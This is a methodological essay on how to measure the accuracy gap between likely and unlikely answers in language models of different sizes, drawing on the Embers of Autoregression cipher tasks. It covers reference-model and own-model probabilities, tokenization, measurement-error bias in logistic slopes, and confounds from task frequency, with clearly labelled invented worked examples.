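# Comparing the effect of output probability on accuracy in language models of different sizes

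## Whose probabilities should sort the answers

In a deterministic task, such as decoding a simple cipher, the input and the instructions fix one correct answer, so it should not matter how common that answer is as a piece of text. Language models nevertheless tend to be more accurate when the correct answer is likely text than when it is unlikely text. The difference between the two accuracies is the accuracy gap. Researchers can compare it across models of different sizes, counted in parameters (the numbers a model adjusts during training), to find out whether it shrinks, grows or stays the same as models get larger.

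To measure the gap, researchers first have to sort the answers by output probability, which is how likely each answer is as a piece of text, judged without the task. That probability depends on the model or corpus used to calculate it. Researchers can use a fixed reference model, corpus counts, or the model they are testing, and their choice affects what the gap means.

A reference model is a single language model that assigns probabilities to the answers for every model in the comparison. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, as the reference model when testing its successors GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. One task was to decode rot-13, a cipher that moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet. A text's log probability is the logarithm of its probability, in units called nats when the logarithm is natural, and it lies further below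 zero the less likely the text is. GPT-2 gave the high-probability answers an average log probability of −58.4 nats, the medium ones −86.3 and the low ones −144.5. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both decoded the same sentences, sorted into these same three groups.

Answers can be sorted by how often they appear in a text corpus instead of by a model's probabilities. For a task where the model counts the words in a list and the answer is a number from 1 to 100, McCoy and colleagues took each number's frequency from the first billion words of C4, a large collection of web text. GPT-4's accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.84 with that frequency, compared with 0.70 with the size of the number. Counts work well for such short answers, but most whole sentences never occur in a corpus, so researchers have to build their scores from shorter pieces. A 5-gram model scores each word by how often it follows the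 four words before it. When the full five-word sequence never occurs, the model uses a shorter one and applies a penalty.

Own-model probability is the probability the tested model assigns to the correct answer in a neutral context, without the task. Ten models therefore assign ten different probabilities to the same answer.

Researchers can use probabilities from a reference model or a corpus to measure how accuracy varies with how common the text is. To measure how much a model's answers depend on the probabilities it assigns, they need that model's own probabilities. The two sets of probabilities can differ. Suppose a large model was trained on far more legal boilerplate than GPT-2 and decodes an enciphered contract clause without error. If the clause is unlikely under GPT-2 but fairly likely under the large model, the success doesn't show how well the large model handles text to which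 it assigns a low probability.

### The case for a common yardstick

The argument for using one language model's probabilities to sort the answers at every model size rests on three premises. The first is that someone who asks a model to decode an oddly worded message wants to know whether the odd wording will make errors more likely, and the wording is equally odd whichever model decodes it. The second is that a comparison across sizes needs "low-probability" to mean the same thing at every size. The third is that the probabilities from a language model trained on broad web text are a fair measure of how common a sentence is, even if nobody has written it before.

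That last premise is questionable because GPT-2, like any other model, has gaps and quirks that affect the probabilities it assigns. How much this matters depends on how the researcher built the items. McCoy and colleagues took their high-probability sentences from news articles, swapped in unlikely words to make the medium set, and shuffled the words of the medium set to make the low one. Almost any competent model would rank those sets in the same order, and they used GPT-2 mainly to confirm it. For their acronym task, by contrast, they used GPT-2 alone to rank about two thousand single words from common to rare, and another reference model might well have put some of those words in different bins.

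Corpus counts don't depend on the quirks of a neural network, and anyone can check them. But developers seldom publish their training data, so the corpus is a substitute, and how closely it matches that data is uncertain. Rot-13 is by far the most common shift cipher in C4, yet GPT-4 decoded shifts of 1 and 3 more accurately than rot-13. McCoy and colleagues suggested that GPT-4's training text may differ meaningfully from C4.

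Counts also correlate more strongly with the probabilities of small models than with those of large ones. In *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction*, Jacobs and Grobol (2026) compared 5-gram scores from Wikipedia with the next-word probabilities of Pythia, a family of open models of different sizes trained on the same data. The rank correlation was 0.57 for the 70-million-parameter model and 0.44 for the 2.8-billion-parameter model. A measure that fits one model better than another can distort the comparison between them, which is the subject of the next section.

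### The case for each model's own probabilities

The argument for sorting answers by the model's own probabilities, rather than GPT-2's, is based on how the model produces an answer. McCoy and colleagues describe a model's task as finding the output that maximises P(output | input). By Bayes' rule, this is the same as maximising P(input | output) × P(output). In a deterministic task, only one output fits the input, so P(input | output) should be enough to determine the answer. But models estimate that term imperfectly, so several outputs remain possible, and P(output) helps determine which one the model produces. In this account, P(output) is the probability assigned by the model doing the task, which GPT-2's probability can at best approximate.

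Sorting answers by GPT-2's probabilities can hide why one model is more accurate than another on unlikely answers. In one test, McCoy and colleagues changed one word of a natural sentence, so that "if they don't come" became "if they don't code", and both GPT models produced the natural wording more often than the correct one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a small model's decoding of the cipher favours "code" by 20 to 1, but its prior probabilities favour "come" by 100 to 1. The combined odds are 5 to 1 for "come", the wrong answer. A larger model with the same priors decodes the cipher better, favouring "code" by 1,000 to 1, so its combined odds are 10 to 1 for "code". It is more accurate on unlikely answers even though its priors favour likely ones just as strongly. Another model might have priors that favour "come" less strongly. Each model's own ratio for the two words would distinguish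 these cases, but GPT-2's ratio is the same whichever model is being tested.

One good objection is that McCoy and colleagues do not claim that a model computes a likelihood and a prior. They use Bayes' rule to describe the problem the model has to solve, so a probability measured outside the task may not be the quantity the model uses during it. Another is that training experience can raise both an answer's probability and its accuracy. A model has probably met the enciphered form of "time" more often than that of "emit", and may decode "time" better for that reason, even if its expectations about the answer have no effect. This confound also affects comparisons that use the same probabilities for every model, but it is a more serious problem for a claim about mechanism.

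The most practical objection to sorting answers by each model's own probabilities is that the scale changes with the model. If a larger model assigns fairly high probabilities to nearly all of the test sentences, sorting by those probabilities gives little evidence about its accuracy on rare text, because the test contained hardly any text that was rare by that measure. The main comparison, which tests whether the accuracy gap shrinks with size, should therefore use the same set of probabilities for every model. Each model's own probabilities are better suited to a second analysis of why the gap changed.

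### Circularity and the neutral context

If answers are sorted by each model's own probabilities, the easiest number to obtain is the probability the model assigns to the correct answer right after the full task prompt. This number is itself a measure of accuracy, so sorting by it can't show how output probability affects accuracy.

To see this, let x be the prompt and y the correct answer, including the marker that ends it. At temperature 1 the model draws its output from its own distribution without sharpening or flattening it, so the output equals y with probability p(y | x). Exact-match scoring awards 1 when the output equals y and 0 otherwise. The expected score on the item is therefore

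1 × p(y | x) + 0 × (1 − p(y | x)) = p(y | x),

and expected accuracy over a whole test is the average of p(y | x) over its items.

If four items have probabilities of 0.9, 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, sorting them by probability gives the upper pair an expected accuracy of 80% and the lower pair 15%. The 65-point gap reflects only that some items were harder than others, and four multiplication problems would produce it just as easily.

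Most tests, including those of McCoy and colleagues, run at temperature 0, where the model always takes the most probable next token (a word or a piece of one). The equality is then no longer exact, but it remains close. If p(y | x) is above one half, each token of y has a probability above one half at its step, so the model is certain to produce y.

The equality holds only for one exact string. Where several strings count as correct, accuracy is the sum of their probabilities, and the probability of any single one can be a poor guide to it. For multiple-choice tests, *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (Schaeffer and Koyejo, 2026) splits the negative log probability of the correct option into a format term for answering with one of the options at all, a decision term for choosing the right one, and a rendering term for spelling it out. Under forced choice, accuracy does not depend on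 the format term. For an untrained model on MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test, the negative log probability of the correct answer was about 135 bits, of which the format term made up 95.5. A cipher task with exact-match scoring leaves much less room for accuracy to differ from the probability of a single string, so the circularity there is nearly complete.

The remedy is to measure the answer's probability where the task cannot influence it. For their acronym task, in which a model joins the first letters of seven words into a new word, McCoy and colleagues had GPT-2 score each possible answer in the frame `The word is "WORD"`. They subtracted the log probability of the part before the word from that of the whole sequence, which left the log probability of the word and its closing quotation mark. They included the mark because it shows that the word has ended, and part of a word's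 improbability may appear only at that point. The same frame works for own-model probabilities, with the tested model in place of GPT-2.

Deleting only the ciphertext from the prompt is not enough, because instructions that mention ciphers raise the probability of cipher vocabulary. An answer about codes would then look more common than it is. When GPT-4 decoded a rarer cipher, words from the instructions leaked into its answers. In one case it wrote "This decryption" where the correct sentence began with "This decision".

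No frame is perfectly neutral either. "The word is" suits a password or a spelling contest better than a preposition, and it does not suit a full sentence. For sentences, the simplest choice is to score the text from the start of a document. For single words, a researcher can repeat the scoring in several frames, such as "She wrote" and "The sign read", and check that the order of the items stays the same. If different words come out as rare in different frames, the bins reflect the frames as much as the words.

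### The selection trap

Even with a neutral context, it is a mistake to sort answers into high and low bins using each model's own probabilities. Each bin then contains different items for different models, and the items also differ in length, spelling, and the difficulty of the input. The following invented case shows how much this can distort the comparison. Two models have exactly the same accuracy on each of four answers, but they assign high probabilities to different answers.

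| Answer | Accuracy of both models | Bin by the smaller model's probabilities | Bin by the larger model's probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | high | high |
| B | 80% | high | low |
| C | 60% | low | high |
| D | 50% | low | low |

For the smaller model, accuracy averages 85% in the high bin and 55% in the low bin, a gap of 30 points. For the larger model, it averages 75% and 65%, a gap of 10. A reader would conclude that the gap shrank by two thirds with model size, although the two models performed identically on every answer.

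On these four answers, the larger model's accuracy is less tied to the probabilities it assigns. But B may be a short word and C a long one. In that case, B was easy for both models because it was short, and the smaller model's probabilities happened to line up with length.

The solution is to give every model the same items and enter own-model probability as a covariate, one of several predictors in a regression. McCoy and colleagues already used logistic regressions with output log probability as a predictor. With several models on the same items, the regression can also include a separate baseline for each item, which absorbs whatever makes the item easy or hard for every model. Own-model probability can then only account for differences between models on the same answer. It accounts for none in the table, where the smaller model gives B a higher probability than C, the larger model does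 the reverse, and the accuracies do not change.

Models trained on similar text tend to agree about which answers are likely, so the differences within an item may be small, and this design will then give an imprecise estimate unless there are many items. If the data are too limited for item baselines, the researcher can instead control directly for likely confounders, such as answer length, number of tokens and the reference model's log probability.

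### Different tokenizers

A tokenizer cuts text into tokens, the units that a language model reads and writes, and different models often use different tokenizers. McCoy and colleagues avoided this difference by choosing two models with the same tokenizer. They note that a model with another tokenizer would have needed new datasets, because they had matched their items by token count. In the acronym task, every word had seven letters and two tokens. Even capitalization can change a word's token count, so 8,920 lowercase words passed this filter but only 2,303 words in capitals did.

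Using each model's own probabilities raises a more basic problem, because they depend on the model's vocabulary and how it splits text into tokens. Suppose two untrained models spread their probability evenly over their vocabularies. One has 50,000 tokens and splits an answer into two, so the answer's negative log probability is 2 × ln 50,000, or 21.6 nats. The other has 200,000 tokens and represents the same answer as one token, so the value is ln 200,000, or 12.2 nats. The two values differ by more than 9 nats, although neither model has learned anything.

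Schaeffer and Koyejo ran this test of untrained models on real text and found that two published tokenizers, both with a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens, differed by 0.88 bits per byte on the same English corpus. They also proved that no metric can have all three of these desirable properties: only the true distribution gets the best score, identical predictions always get the same score, and untrained models get equal scores regardless of tokenizer. Researchers therefore cannot eliminate the problem by normalisation.

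In a regression, a separate constant for each model removes any offset that is the same for all answers, but not one that varies with the number of tokens. Such an offset matters because common words tend to need fewer tokens than rare ones. *You should evaluate your language model on marginal likelihood over tokenisations* (Cao and Rimell, 2021) points out that tokenizers are language models too, although far weaker than the networks built on top of them. Even an untrained network with a good tokenizer gives common words a higher probability than rare ones. It therefore makes sense to include each answer's token count under each model's tokenizer as a separate covariate.

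### Summed, per-token and per-character scores

The probability of a string is the product of its token probabilities, so its log probability is a sum. Longer answers have lower sums, and many researchers correct for this by dividing by the number of tokens, characters or bytes. Dividing can reverse the order of two answers. Suppose a model gives "no" a log probability of −4 as one token, and "unquestionably" −9 as three tokens. "No" is far more probable by the sum, but "unquestionably" scores higher per token (−3 against −4) and per character (about −0.64 against −2).

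Per-token scores are the worst choice for comparing models with different tokenizers. *Apples to Apples?* (2026) compared six metrics on 50 small models covering ten languages and five vocabulary sizes. In every language, models with smaller vocabularies looked better per token because their tokenizers split the text into more tokens, so the total was divided by a larger number. The summed score showed no significant correlation with the number of tokens, characters or bytes.

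Scores per byte are more contentious. *Byte Language Models* (2026) compares models across tokenizers using bits per byte, which it calculates by multiplying the average loss per token by the number of tokens per byte and converting nats to bits. *Apples to Apples?* accepts the measure within a single language, but Schaeffer and Koyejo deny that it is neutral. The dispute matters less here than it may seem, because a given answer has the same number of bytes whichever model scores it, so dividing by bytes cannot change which model gives the answer the higher probability. The tokenizer already affects the summed log probability, and the division does not remove that effect.

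Strictly, an answer's output log probability is the sum of its token log probabilities. The cleanest way to use this sum is to compare sets of answers matched for length. In all three sets of rot-13 answers, the sentences averaged 98.7 characters and 19.7 tokens, so the sets rank the same per token (about −3.0 for the high-probability set and −7.3 for the low-probability set) as they do by sum. When a task does not allow such matching, length belongs in the regression as a separate covariate, because dividing the sum by length would hide the effect of length inside the score.

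### Text with more than one tokenization

Language models assign probability to sequences of tokens, and several sequences can spell the same string. Chirkova, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023), in *Should you marginalize over possible tokenizations?*, give the example of a vocabulary with the tokens a, ab, b, c, ca and cab, where the string "cab" can be split as cab, ca/b, c/ab or c/a/b. If a model assigns these 0.0100, 0.0006, 0.0003 and 0.0001, the string's true probability is the total, 0.0110. Standard practice is to score only the tokenizer's default version, which gives 0.0100 and makes the log probability about 0.1 nat too low.

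The number of possible tokenizations grows exponentially with length, so nobody can add up all their probabilities for a long text. Cao and Rimell estimated the total by importance sampling. They drew random tokenizations, scored each with the model, and adjusted each score for how likely the draw was. They argue that researchers should evaluate models on this total. Using it improved perplexity, a standard measure of prediction error, by up to 1.9% in their English data, with the largest effect on scientific abstracts unlike the training text. Chirkova and colleagues found that the log-likelihood changed by less than 0.5% in most of their datasets and by about 2% at most.

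Those errors are small compared with the contrasts being studied. Two per cent of −58.4 is about 1.2, while the high and low rot-13 sets lie 86 apart. However, standard scoring makes rare words look somewhat rarer than they are. On Wikipedia text, the sampling method of Chirkova and colleagues gave the default tokenization a probability above 0.999 for common words such as "larger", but below one half for words like "temnospondyls". A study that sorts single words into fine bins should check for this error, but one that compares natural sentences with shuffled ones can probably ignore it.

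A related error is to ignore whether a word has ended. *How to Compute the Probability of a Word* (Pimentel and Meister, 2024) shows that many studies computed word probabilities incorrectly for models whose tokens indicate where words begin, such as the GPT family and Pythia. After "She saw the", the probability of the token "mark" includes the cases where the model goes on to write "marker" or "marked". The correction multiplies the token's probability by the probability that a new word (or the end of the text) follows "mark", and divides by the probability that a new word follows "the". If the token's probability is 0.02 and the other two probabilities are 0.7 and 0.98, the word "mark" has a probability of about 0.014.

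Pimentel and Meister repeated two earlier lines of research with the correction and found that the conclusions held, but the measured quantities changed by statistically significant amounts. The closing quotation mark in the acronym frame has a similar effect to the correction, because a model about to write "marker" would not put a quotation mark after "mark".

### Instruction tuning and hidden probabilities

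Most models that people use have gone through instruction tuning, a later phase of training that teaches them to respond to requests, and this changes the probabilities they assign to text. When a chat model begins a reply with an empty context, "Certainly" may be a likely first word and the first word of a news report an unlikely one, although news reports are common on the web. These probabilities correctly describe what the model would write at that point, but they are a poor measure of the model's estimate of how common the text is.

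McCoy and colleagues left instruction tuning out of their analysis because they conjectured that the much longer phase of next-word prediction does more to shape a model. That is a reasonable starting point, but it doesn't help with measuring output probabilities. If a developer has published the base model, from before instruction tuning, a researcher can take the probabilities from it. The study should then report that they come from a closely related model, not the tested one. Another option is to put the answer inside a passage of ordinary prose, where a chat model is less likely to predict a reply, and check whether the base and tuned versions rank the answers similarly.

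Some commercial interfaces return text without log probabilities. In principle, a researcher can estimate a probability by sampling many times and counting, but for a word with a probability of one in a thousand, it takes about 100,000 samples to bring the standard error down to a tenth of the value. For a sentence with a log probability of −58.4 in nats, the expected wait for a single occurrence is over 10²⁵ samples. An interface that lists only the few most likely tokens at each step is not much better, because it omits the improbable tokens and so leaves data missing in the low-probability condition. With either kind of interface, researchers cannot practically sort answers by the tested model's own probabilities. They have to use a reference model or a corpus, either of which can score the answers without access to the tested model.

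## How a fixed yardstick can fit one model better than another

A reference model labels the same answers as low-probability for every tested model, but the tested models may not all assign those answers equally low probabilities. Suppose the accuracy of two models depends equally on the probabilities each model assigns, and one model's probabilities are much like GPT-2's. That model's accuracy will follow GPT-2's probabilities closely. The other model's accuracy will follow them more loosely, and its probability slope (the change in the log-odds of a correct answer, ln(accuracy / (1 − accuracy)), for each added nat of log probability) will usually be smaller. A researcher could easily mistake this smaller slope for lower sensitivity to probability.

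This problem can affect the separate regressions that McCoy and colleagues ran for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In Pig Latin, which moves the opening consonants of a word to its end and adds "ay", output probability had a significant effect on both models (p < 10⁻¹¹ and p < 10⁻¹⁴). This is good evidence that both are sensitive to output probability, but it can't show which is more sensitive, because each slope also depends on how well GPT-2's probabilities match that model's own. The problem applies only to claims about how much a model's accuracy depends on its own probabilities, not to claims about how much odd wording reduces accuracy.

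### Spread and scatter

Let r be the reference model's log probability for an answer, and x the tested model's own log probability for it in a neutral context. A simple way to relate them is

x = a + b·r + e.

The constant a shifts every answer's value equally, so the regression's intercept absorbs it. The spread parameter b describes how much the tested model stretches or compresses the scale. If b is 0.7, two answers that are 10 nats apart under the reference are, on average, 7 nats apart under the tested model. The last term, e, is the scatter in the tested model's values that can't be predicted from the reference. It averages zero and is independent of r.

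Now suppose that the log-odds of a correct answer are α + βx, where β is the true slope. Substituting for x gives

log-odds = (α + βa) + βb·r + βe.

Without scatter, the slope against r is βb, so with b = 0.7 it is 30% below the true slope β. GPT-2's averages for the high and low rot-13 sets are 86 nats apart. For a model with b = 0.7, the gap would be about 60 nats. With a true slope of 0.03 per nat, that model's log-odds would differ by 1.8 between the sets, compared with 2.6 for a model with b = 1. The log-odds of both models change by the same amount per nat of their own log probability, but the model with b = 0.7 has a smaller difference in log probability between the answers.

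Scatter flattens the slope in another way. For example, a group of answers with the same reference value might have average log-odds of 2, which corresponds to 88% accuracy. If scatter puts half of them at 3.2 and half at 0.8, their accuracies are 96% and 69%. The group's mean accuracy is then 82.5%, which corresponds to log-odds of only 1.55. A group centred on log-odds of 0 stays at 50%, because its two halves are equally far above and below. Averaging therefore moves a group's log-odds towards 0, and the shift is larger for groups further from 0.

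For normally distributed scatter, the size of the effect follows from a close match between two curves. The logistic function of u is nearly equal to Φ(cu), where Φ is the cumulative normal curve and c = 16√3/(15π), so c² is about 0.346. At a given r, the log-odds vary around their mean m with variance β²Var(e). The average of Φ(cu) over that variation is exactly Φ(cm / √(1 + c²β²Var(e))). Converting back to the logistic function gives

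measured slope ≈ βb / √(1 + 0.346·β²·Var(e)).

With β = 0.03, b = 1 and a scatter standard deviation of 40 nats, β²Var(e) is 1.44 and the square root in the formula is 1.22, so the slope falls by about 18%. With the same scatter and b = 0.7, it falls by 43%, from 0.030 to 0.017. *Inconsistent treatment estimates from mis-specified logistic regression analyses of randomized trials* (2014) derives the same shrinkage for medical trials that leave out a variable affecting the outcome. There, the formula is exact for probit regression, which uses the normal curve throughout, with c² replaced by 1.

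### Two kinds of measurement error

Statisticians call the scatter in this model Berkson error. *Challenges and pitfalls in analyzing, reporting, and interpreting health effects* gives the example of researchers who assign each person their group's exposure level, while the true exposures vary around it. In classical measurement error, the noise is in the measurement, so the reference value would be the tested model's value plus noise, r = x + u.

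*Measurement error in time-series analysis* explains that, in a simple linear regression, Berkson error causes no bias, whereas classical error multiplies the slope by the reliability ratio, Var(x) / (Var(x) + Var(u)). If the model's own values (x) have a standard deviation of 40 nats and the noise (u) has one of 20, the ratio is 1,600/2,000, or 0.8. Choosing answers from a wider range, so that the standard deviation of x is 80 nats, raises the ratio to 0.94 if the noise stays the same. A wider range would not reduce the shrinkage from Berkson scatter, which depends on Var(e) and β.

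In logistic regression the reliability ratio is only approximate. *Sensitivity analysis for random measurement error using regression calibration and simulation-extrapolation* reports that the approximation works when the effect is small to moderate, the measurement error is small, or both. If all the variables are normal, classical noise with a ratio of 0.8 is equivalent to setting b = 0.8 in the equation for x and adding scatter of about 18 nats. With β = 0.03, the scatter raises the total loss from the 20% predicted by the ratio alone to about 24%.

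The classical description doesn't quite fit, because GPT-2's probabilities are not noisy measurements of another model's. The Berkson description requires the scatter to be independent of r. A researcher can avoid choosing between them by regressing the model's own values on the reference values, which estimates b and the scatter for the answers in the test.

Accuracy data alone can't supply these estimates. Only the product βb enters the equation, so b and β can't be estimated separately, however many items are tested. The scatter is almost as hard to estimate. Shklyar (2015) proved in *Identifiability of logistic regression with homoscedastic error* that when the error variance is unknown, the data can determine the regression coefficients if the observed predictor takes more than three values. This result doesn't cover a design with only high, medium and low bins, each with a single value.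 More values help in principle, but scatter changes the shape of the accuracy curve so little that a realistic test would rarely detect it.

### Does the spread change with model size?

Some of the clearest evidence comes from research on human reading. Psycholinguists use surprisal, the negative log probability of a word given the words before it, to predict how long people take to read the word. *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit* (Oh and Schuler, 2022) compared 17 models from GPT-2 and two open families, GPT-Neo and OPT, ranging from about 124 million to 66 billion parameters. It examined the words for which larger models predicted reading times worse. On nouns and adjectives, average surprisal was typically more than 2 bits (1.4 nats) lower in the largest models than in the smallest. On modal verbs such as "could", the difference was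 under 1 bit (0.7 nats). Modals are common and predictable, so surprisal fell mainly for improbable words, which implies a b below 1 for the larger models when a small one is the reference.

Oh, Yue and Schuler (2024) tested word frequency directly in *Frequency Explains the Inverse Correlation of Large Language Models' Size*. They added the Pythia models and sorted the words in four collections of reading data into fifths by frequency, using counts from about 33 billion tokens of the Pile, a large collection of English text. The difference in surprisal between small and large models was greatest on the rarest fifth, which again implies a b below 1. During Pythia's training, size made little difference up to step 1,000, and the larger models began to assign lower surprisal at step 2,000. The spread therefore depends on training as well as size, and two models with the same number of parameters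 may need different values of b.

The reading studies also show that a change of spread can change a coefficient. Larger models' surprisals were smaller, and Oh and Schuler found that the regression coefficients were larger to compensate, even though the readers and their reading times were the same. These studies used older models, but *A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal* (2026) also lists unusually accurate prediction of rare words among the reasons why larger models fit reading times worse.

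I would expect less compression on a cipher test whose low-probability answers are shuffled sentences.

Oh and colleagues found that when they cut the context to the last 49, 24 or 9 tokens, surprisal on rare words rose more for the larger models, so part of those models' advantage came from earlier context. A shuffled sentence has little such context, so a larger model could gain more on the natural sentences than on the shuffled ones. That would make b greater than 1 and exaggerate the larger model's slope.

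In *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (2022), Xia, Artetxe and colleagues replaced between 20% and 100% of the tokens in ordinary text with random ones and measured the perplexity of the results under OPT models of 125 million to 175 billion parameters. Perplexity tended to fall as model size increased, even when every token was random. If the log probability of natural and random text rose by the same number of nats, only a would change. An unequal rise would change b, and the downward trend alone doesn't show which happened. The direction of the bias on shuffled sentences is therefore unknown until someone measures it on the test items.

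### Does the scatter change?

*Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) tests how well three simple measures explain the log probability that a model gives a word: the word's frequency, its 5-gram probability and its similarity in meaning to the preceding words. The models included Pythia models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, and the main dataset had 77,999 words from web sentences that were not in the training data. Early in training, the three measures explained up to 98% of the variance in log probability. That share then fell, most in the largest models, but stayed above half.

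This decline implies more scatter, relative to the spread, around a reference built from the three measures. By the end of training, word frequency also had less weight in larger models than in smaller ones, and 5-gram probability had more, so the amount of scatter depends on which measure is the yardstick. The main regressions standardized every variable, which removes absolute differences in spread, so they can't show whether b changed.

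Jacobs and Grobol found that the correlation with 5-gram scores was lower in larger Pythia models. This need not conflict with the result from Michaelov and colleagues, who estimated a regression weight with word frequency held fixed and used the Pile for the Pythia models. Jacobs and Grobol calculated a rank correlation and took their 5-gram counts from Wikipedia. They also compared the models with cloze probabilities, the share of people who supply a given word when they complete a sentence, using 3,085 sentence openings with at least 100 responses each. Agreement with people generally rose with model size. A yardstick made from human guesses would therefore fit the larger models better, and one made from Wikipedia 5-grams would fit the smaller ones better. Both results concern the order of the words, so they imply a change in scatter relative to spread but do not determine b.

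Some scatter arises even between models of the same size. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared Pythia models of the same size whose training runs differed only in their random starting point. By the end of training, larger models agreed more than smaller ones. The runs came to agree on frequent tokens, but on infrequent ones they ended further apart than they had begun. This is evidence that scatter varies along the scale, contrary to the assumption that e is independent of r. If the low-probability answers have the most scatter, a single figure for Var(e) will understate the distortion there.

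The scatter can be expressed in nats using Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. *Mapping 1,000+ Language Models via the Log-Likelihood Vector* (2025) shows that twice the KL divergence between two models is approximately the variance, across texts, of the difference between their log probabilities. The approximation assumes both models describe the texts well. In *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (2025), Kishino, Takase and colleagues measured the divergence of the 410-million-parameter Pythia model from other Pythia models on 10,000 texts averaging 972 bytes. The last column below converts their figures.

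| Model compared with Pythia-410M | KL divergence (bits per byte) | Standard deviation of the difference (nats per text) |
|---|---|---|
| Same size, different random seed | 0.11 | 12 |
| 1 billion parameters | 0.28 | 19 |
| 1.4 billion | 0.52 | 26 |
| 2.8 billion | 1.0 | 37 |
| 6.9 billion | 1.7 | 48 |

The disagreement grows steadily with the difference in size. The variance of x − r equals (b − 1)²Var(r) + Var(e), so either a change in spread or more scatter could produce this trend.

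The texts are also about ten times as long as a rot-13 sentence. For a sentence of 99 characters, the 48 nats becomes about 15 if the differences between models build up independently along a text, and about 5 if they build up in proportion to length. The 40 nats in the earlier example would therefore be a lot for one natural sentence. With a true slope of 0.03 per nat, even 15 nats of scatter lowers the measured slope by less than 4%. But the reduction depends on the product of slope and scatter, and with a true slope of 0.1 the same 15 nats would lower the measured slope by 25%.

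### Checks on the yardstick

If the tested models provide log probabilities, the most informative check is to score every answer with each model in a neutral context and regress those values on the reference. The study should report the slope b and the standard deviation of the residuals for each model. A correlation is not enough, because Fehlauer and colleagues point out that two models that predict from word frequency alone, and differ only in temperature, have surprisals with a correlation close to one. Temperature stretches or compresses the scale, so b could be far from 1 even when the correlation is high. A plot of the residuals against r will show whether rare answers have more scatter than common ones.

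With these two estimates, a researcher can undo the distortion. If m is the slope measured against the reference, solving the earlier formula for β gives

β ≈ m / √(b² − 0.346·m²·Var(e)).

For m = 0.0172, b = 0.7 and scatter of 40 nats, this gives 0.030. The researcher can also estimate β directly by using the model's own log probabilities as the predictor. If the two estimates disagree, the simple equation for x probably omits something, such as answer length, which may affect both the scatter and the accuracy.

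Repeating the analysis with references of different sizes tests for a bias that favours models resembling the reference. Suppose two models both have a true slope of 0.03. The smaller model's log probabilities are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 40 nats, and the larger model's values follow them with b = 0.8 and scatter of 20 nats. Using each model in turn as the reference gives these slopes:

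| Reference | Measured slope, smaller model | Measured slope, larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller model | 0.030 | 0.023 |
| Larger model | 0.025 | 0.030 |

Each model looks more sensitive to output probability when that probability is measured with the model itself, so the reference should not be one of the models in the comparison. A good set of references would include small and large models from more than one family and a score based on corpus counts. Changing only the corpus is a weaker test. When Michaelov and colleagues replaced n-gram counts from the Pile with counts from OpenWebText, another web collection, their results barely changed.

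A study should report slopes both per nat and per standard deviation, because they measure different things. When all models are tested against one fixed reference, the standard deviation is the same for each, so the conversion can't change their order, though it does make slopes from different references easier to compare. When each model's own probabilities are used, the order can change. A slope of 0.03 per nat is 1.2 per standard deviation for a model whose values have a standard deviation of 40 nats, but only 0.84 for one with 28. The log-odds change by the same amount per nat in both models, but they vary less across the test in the second because its values are closer together.

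The final test is to rank the models by slope under each reference. If the ranking stays the same, a poor match with one particular reference is unlikely to explain it. Agreement is weaker evidence when all the references were trained on similar text, since they may share the same errors. If the ranking reverses as the reference model gets larger, there is no basis for concluding which model is more sensitive.

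For models that don't reveal log probabilities, a researcher can still calculate how large the mismatch would have to be to explain a difference in slopes. Suppose one model's measured slope is half another's, but both have a true slope of 0.03. If b = 1 for both and the steeper model has no scatter, the other would need scatter of about 98 nats. That is more than the distance between the high and low rot-13 sets, so scatter is an implausible explanation for the whole difference. A b of 0.5 in the shallower model would also halve its slope, and the researcher can look for signs of such strong compression in open models of similar sizes, scored on the same answers.

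## Separating output probability from input probability and task frequency

Even a perfect measure of output probability would not show why a model fails on unlikely answers, because those answers may also come with less likely inputs or from a rarer task, and either could lower accuracy by itself. Input probability is how likely the input text is, and task frequency is how often a task, or a variant of it, appears in training text. The effects of both can change with model size, so the accuracy gap between likely and unlikely answers can shrink or grow for reasons unrelated to output probability.

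### Why one factor can pass for another

In a deterministic task, the instructions and the input determine the answer, so a researcher can't change only one of the three. For example, the first letters of "story, aisle, pearl" spell SAP. If the researcher asks for the second letters instead, a much rarer request, the answer becomes TIE. To keep SAP as the answer, the researcher also needs a new list, such as "usual, paper, opera".

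McCoy and colleagues controlled for inputs and answers separately by running a test of linear functions twice. The common function was 9x/5 + 32, which converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, and the rare one was 7x/5 + 31. With the same inputs for both functions, GPT-4 scored 33% on the common one and 0% on the rare one. With inputs that gave both functions the same answers, it scored 44% and 0%. The gap appeared both when the inputs matched and when the answers matched, so task frequency is a more likely cause than a difference in either.

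The factors also look alike in the Bayesian account of how a model settles on an answer. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped*, argue that a rare task adds noise to the model's estimate of how well each answer fits the input, and that a rare input can do the same. This noise lowers accuracy and gives the answer's own probability more influence on what the model writes. In an extreme example from the 2023 tests by McCoy and colleagues, GPT-4's attempts at rot-10, a rare cipher, were on average 68 single-character edits from the correct sentence, compared with 3 for rot-13, and some were famous quotations.

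Confusing these factors is especially risky when comparing models of different sizes, because a larger model may have learned a rare task that a smaller one has not. The accuracies below are invented.

| Model | Common task, likely answers | Common task, unlikely answers | Rare task, likely answers | Rare task, unlikely answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller | 60% | 40% | 15% | 5% |
| Larger | 80% | 60% | 75% | 55% |

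Suppose a poorly designed test takes its likely answers from the common task and its unlikely answers from the rare one. The accuracy gap between likely and unlikely answers is then 55 points for the smaller model (60% against 5%) and 25 points for the larger (80% against 55%), so it appears to shrink by more than half. Within the common task, however, the gap is 20 points for both models, and within the rare task it grows from 10 points for the smaller model to 20 for the larger.

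Real models differ in this way. GPT-3.5 decoded 21% of likely sentences in rot-13 and none in any other shift cipher. GPT-4 also decoded 82% in rot-1 and 76% in rot-3, but only 2% in rot-2.

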